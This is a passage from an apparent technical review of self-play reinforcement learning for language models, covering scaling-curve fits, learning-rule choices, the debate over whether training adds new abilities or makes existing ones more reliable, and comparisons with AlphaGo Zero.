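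Larger batches, longer answers, a larger model and more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer all raised the performance ceiling, A. The change in arithmetic raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting some machines keep generating answers while others updated the network mainly saved time. But when Khatri and colleagues removed single components from the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly changed, even without the more precise arithmetic, so the components seem to partly substitute for one another. Removing them mostly affected how much compute was needed to approach the ceiling. For example, replacing the recipe's learning rule with an older one lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, so reaching 90% of the total gain takes 3.5 times as much compute as reaching half of it, instead of 3.0 times.

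The best learning rule also depends on the task. Khatri and colleagues chose a rule called CISPO because it raised the maximum performance that training could reach. Bailey and colleagues tried three rules on Lean proofs, and CISPO did worst because it made the solver's answers too uniform.

A team could apply the method to self-play by testing every version of a model on the same held-out problems and fitting one curve per run. Eight runs, covering every combination of two starting models, self-made or human-made problems, and two algorithms, would show which changes raise A by more than the variation between repeated runs and which only save compute. Bailey and colleagues did part of this and estimated a ceiling 7% higher for SGS than for reinforcement learning alone. Their estimates varied by 1.1% when they left out some of the data, but that figure excludes variation between repeated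 runs. They also counted every theorem the model had ever proved, which would hide a decline like R-Zero's because such a count can never fall.

The formula also assumes that model size and training data stay fixed, but in self-play a problem-setter keeps changing the data. A run could therefore level off and then rise again when the problem-setter finds a new kind of problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most teams' compute budgets. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits well, as it does for Elo in board games, but it gives no information about the ceiling.

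### New ability or better use of pretraining

Researchers disagree about whether self-play training gives a model new abilities or makes it use the abilities it gained in pretraining more reliably. The gains depend on the starting model, which supports the second view. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on logic puzzles without outside answers. A 1B model's accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while a 4B model's rose by 31% relative to its starting value. The paper suggests that a model needs to solve about 30% of the puzzles at the start, or errors in its own judgements will outweigh the useful training signal.

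Wei and colleagues argue that self-play without outside data cannot supply facts that don't follow from the rules or from what the model already knows. Similarly, a person who could only use a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python, but not what programmers have learned from building real software. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) also argues that finite information limits such training.

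This limit does not rule out new skills, since Go's rules fit on a page and AlphaGo Zero still learned superhuman play from them. Mathematics is similar, because proofs follow from axioms. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the theorems are well enough connected and the trained prover meets certain assumptions. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL as practical evidence. In that run, a 1.5B model trained for about 2,000 steps reportedly learned solution strategies beyond those of the starting model.

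One way to test whether training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable is to give the starting model many attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p, it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, its chance of success is about 8% with 8 attempts and 92% with 256. Training that raises p from 1% to 60% looks like a new ability in a test with one attempt, even though the starting model could already solve the problem.

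SGS did better than parallel sampling, which uses the compute for more attempts instead of training. This favours the view that training added something, at least for these theorems and this amount of compute. The test cannot settle the matter, because a model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so enough attempts could eventually produce almost any proof. If a tiny probability counted as capability, even AlphaGo Zero's random starting network could already play a perfect game. It is more useful to ask how many attempts the training saves, and whether making that many would have been feasible.

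### What board games provide

Go has an exact winner, and the program is meant to learn to win. Lean and Python can check answers exactly, but they can't check whether a problem was worth solving, so SGS needs a guide. Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after reading many generated problems and noting their flaws, so the guide also depends on human judgement. The games in SPIRAL have exact winners, but winning at tic-tac-toe is not the main purpose of training a language model. No program can decide the result for most writing and advice.

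In self-play, a Go program always has an opponent of its own strength. SPIRAL gives a language model the same advantage. Its model won between 51% and 52% of games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. When a model was trained against a fixed Gemini model instead, its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, and then its reasoning stopped improving.

A problem-setter has to learn the right difficulty for the solver. In a simple model from *DARC* (2026), the solver's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)), and the setter aims for 50%. If the solver's ability rises by 1, its success rate on the old problems rises to 73%, and the setter must raise the difficulty by 1 to return it to 50%. *DARC* argues that this makes training both together inherently unstable, so it trains them separately.

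The third missing feature is search that reliably improves on the network. AlphaGo Zero learned from move probabilities that 1,600 simulations had refined, while Absolute Zero and SPIRAL give one reward to a whole response, much like the policy gradient in the 2016 AlphaGo. Sampling several answers and learning from the correct ones is a weak substitute for search because it helps least on the problems the model most needs to learn. At a solve rate of 25%, eight attempts include a correct answer 90% of the time, but at 0.1% they do so less than 1% of the time. SGS works around this by setting easier problems that lead up to the hard ones.
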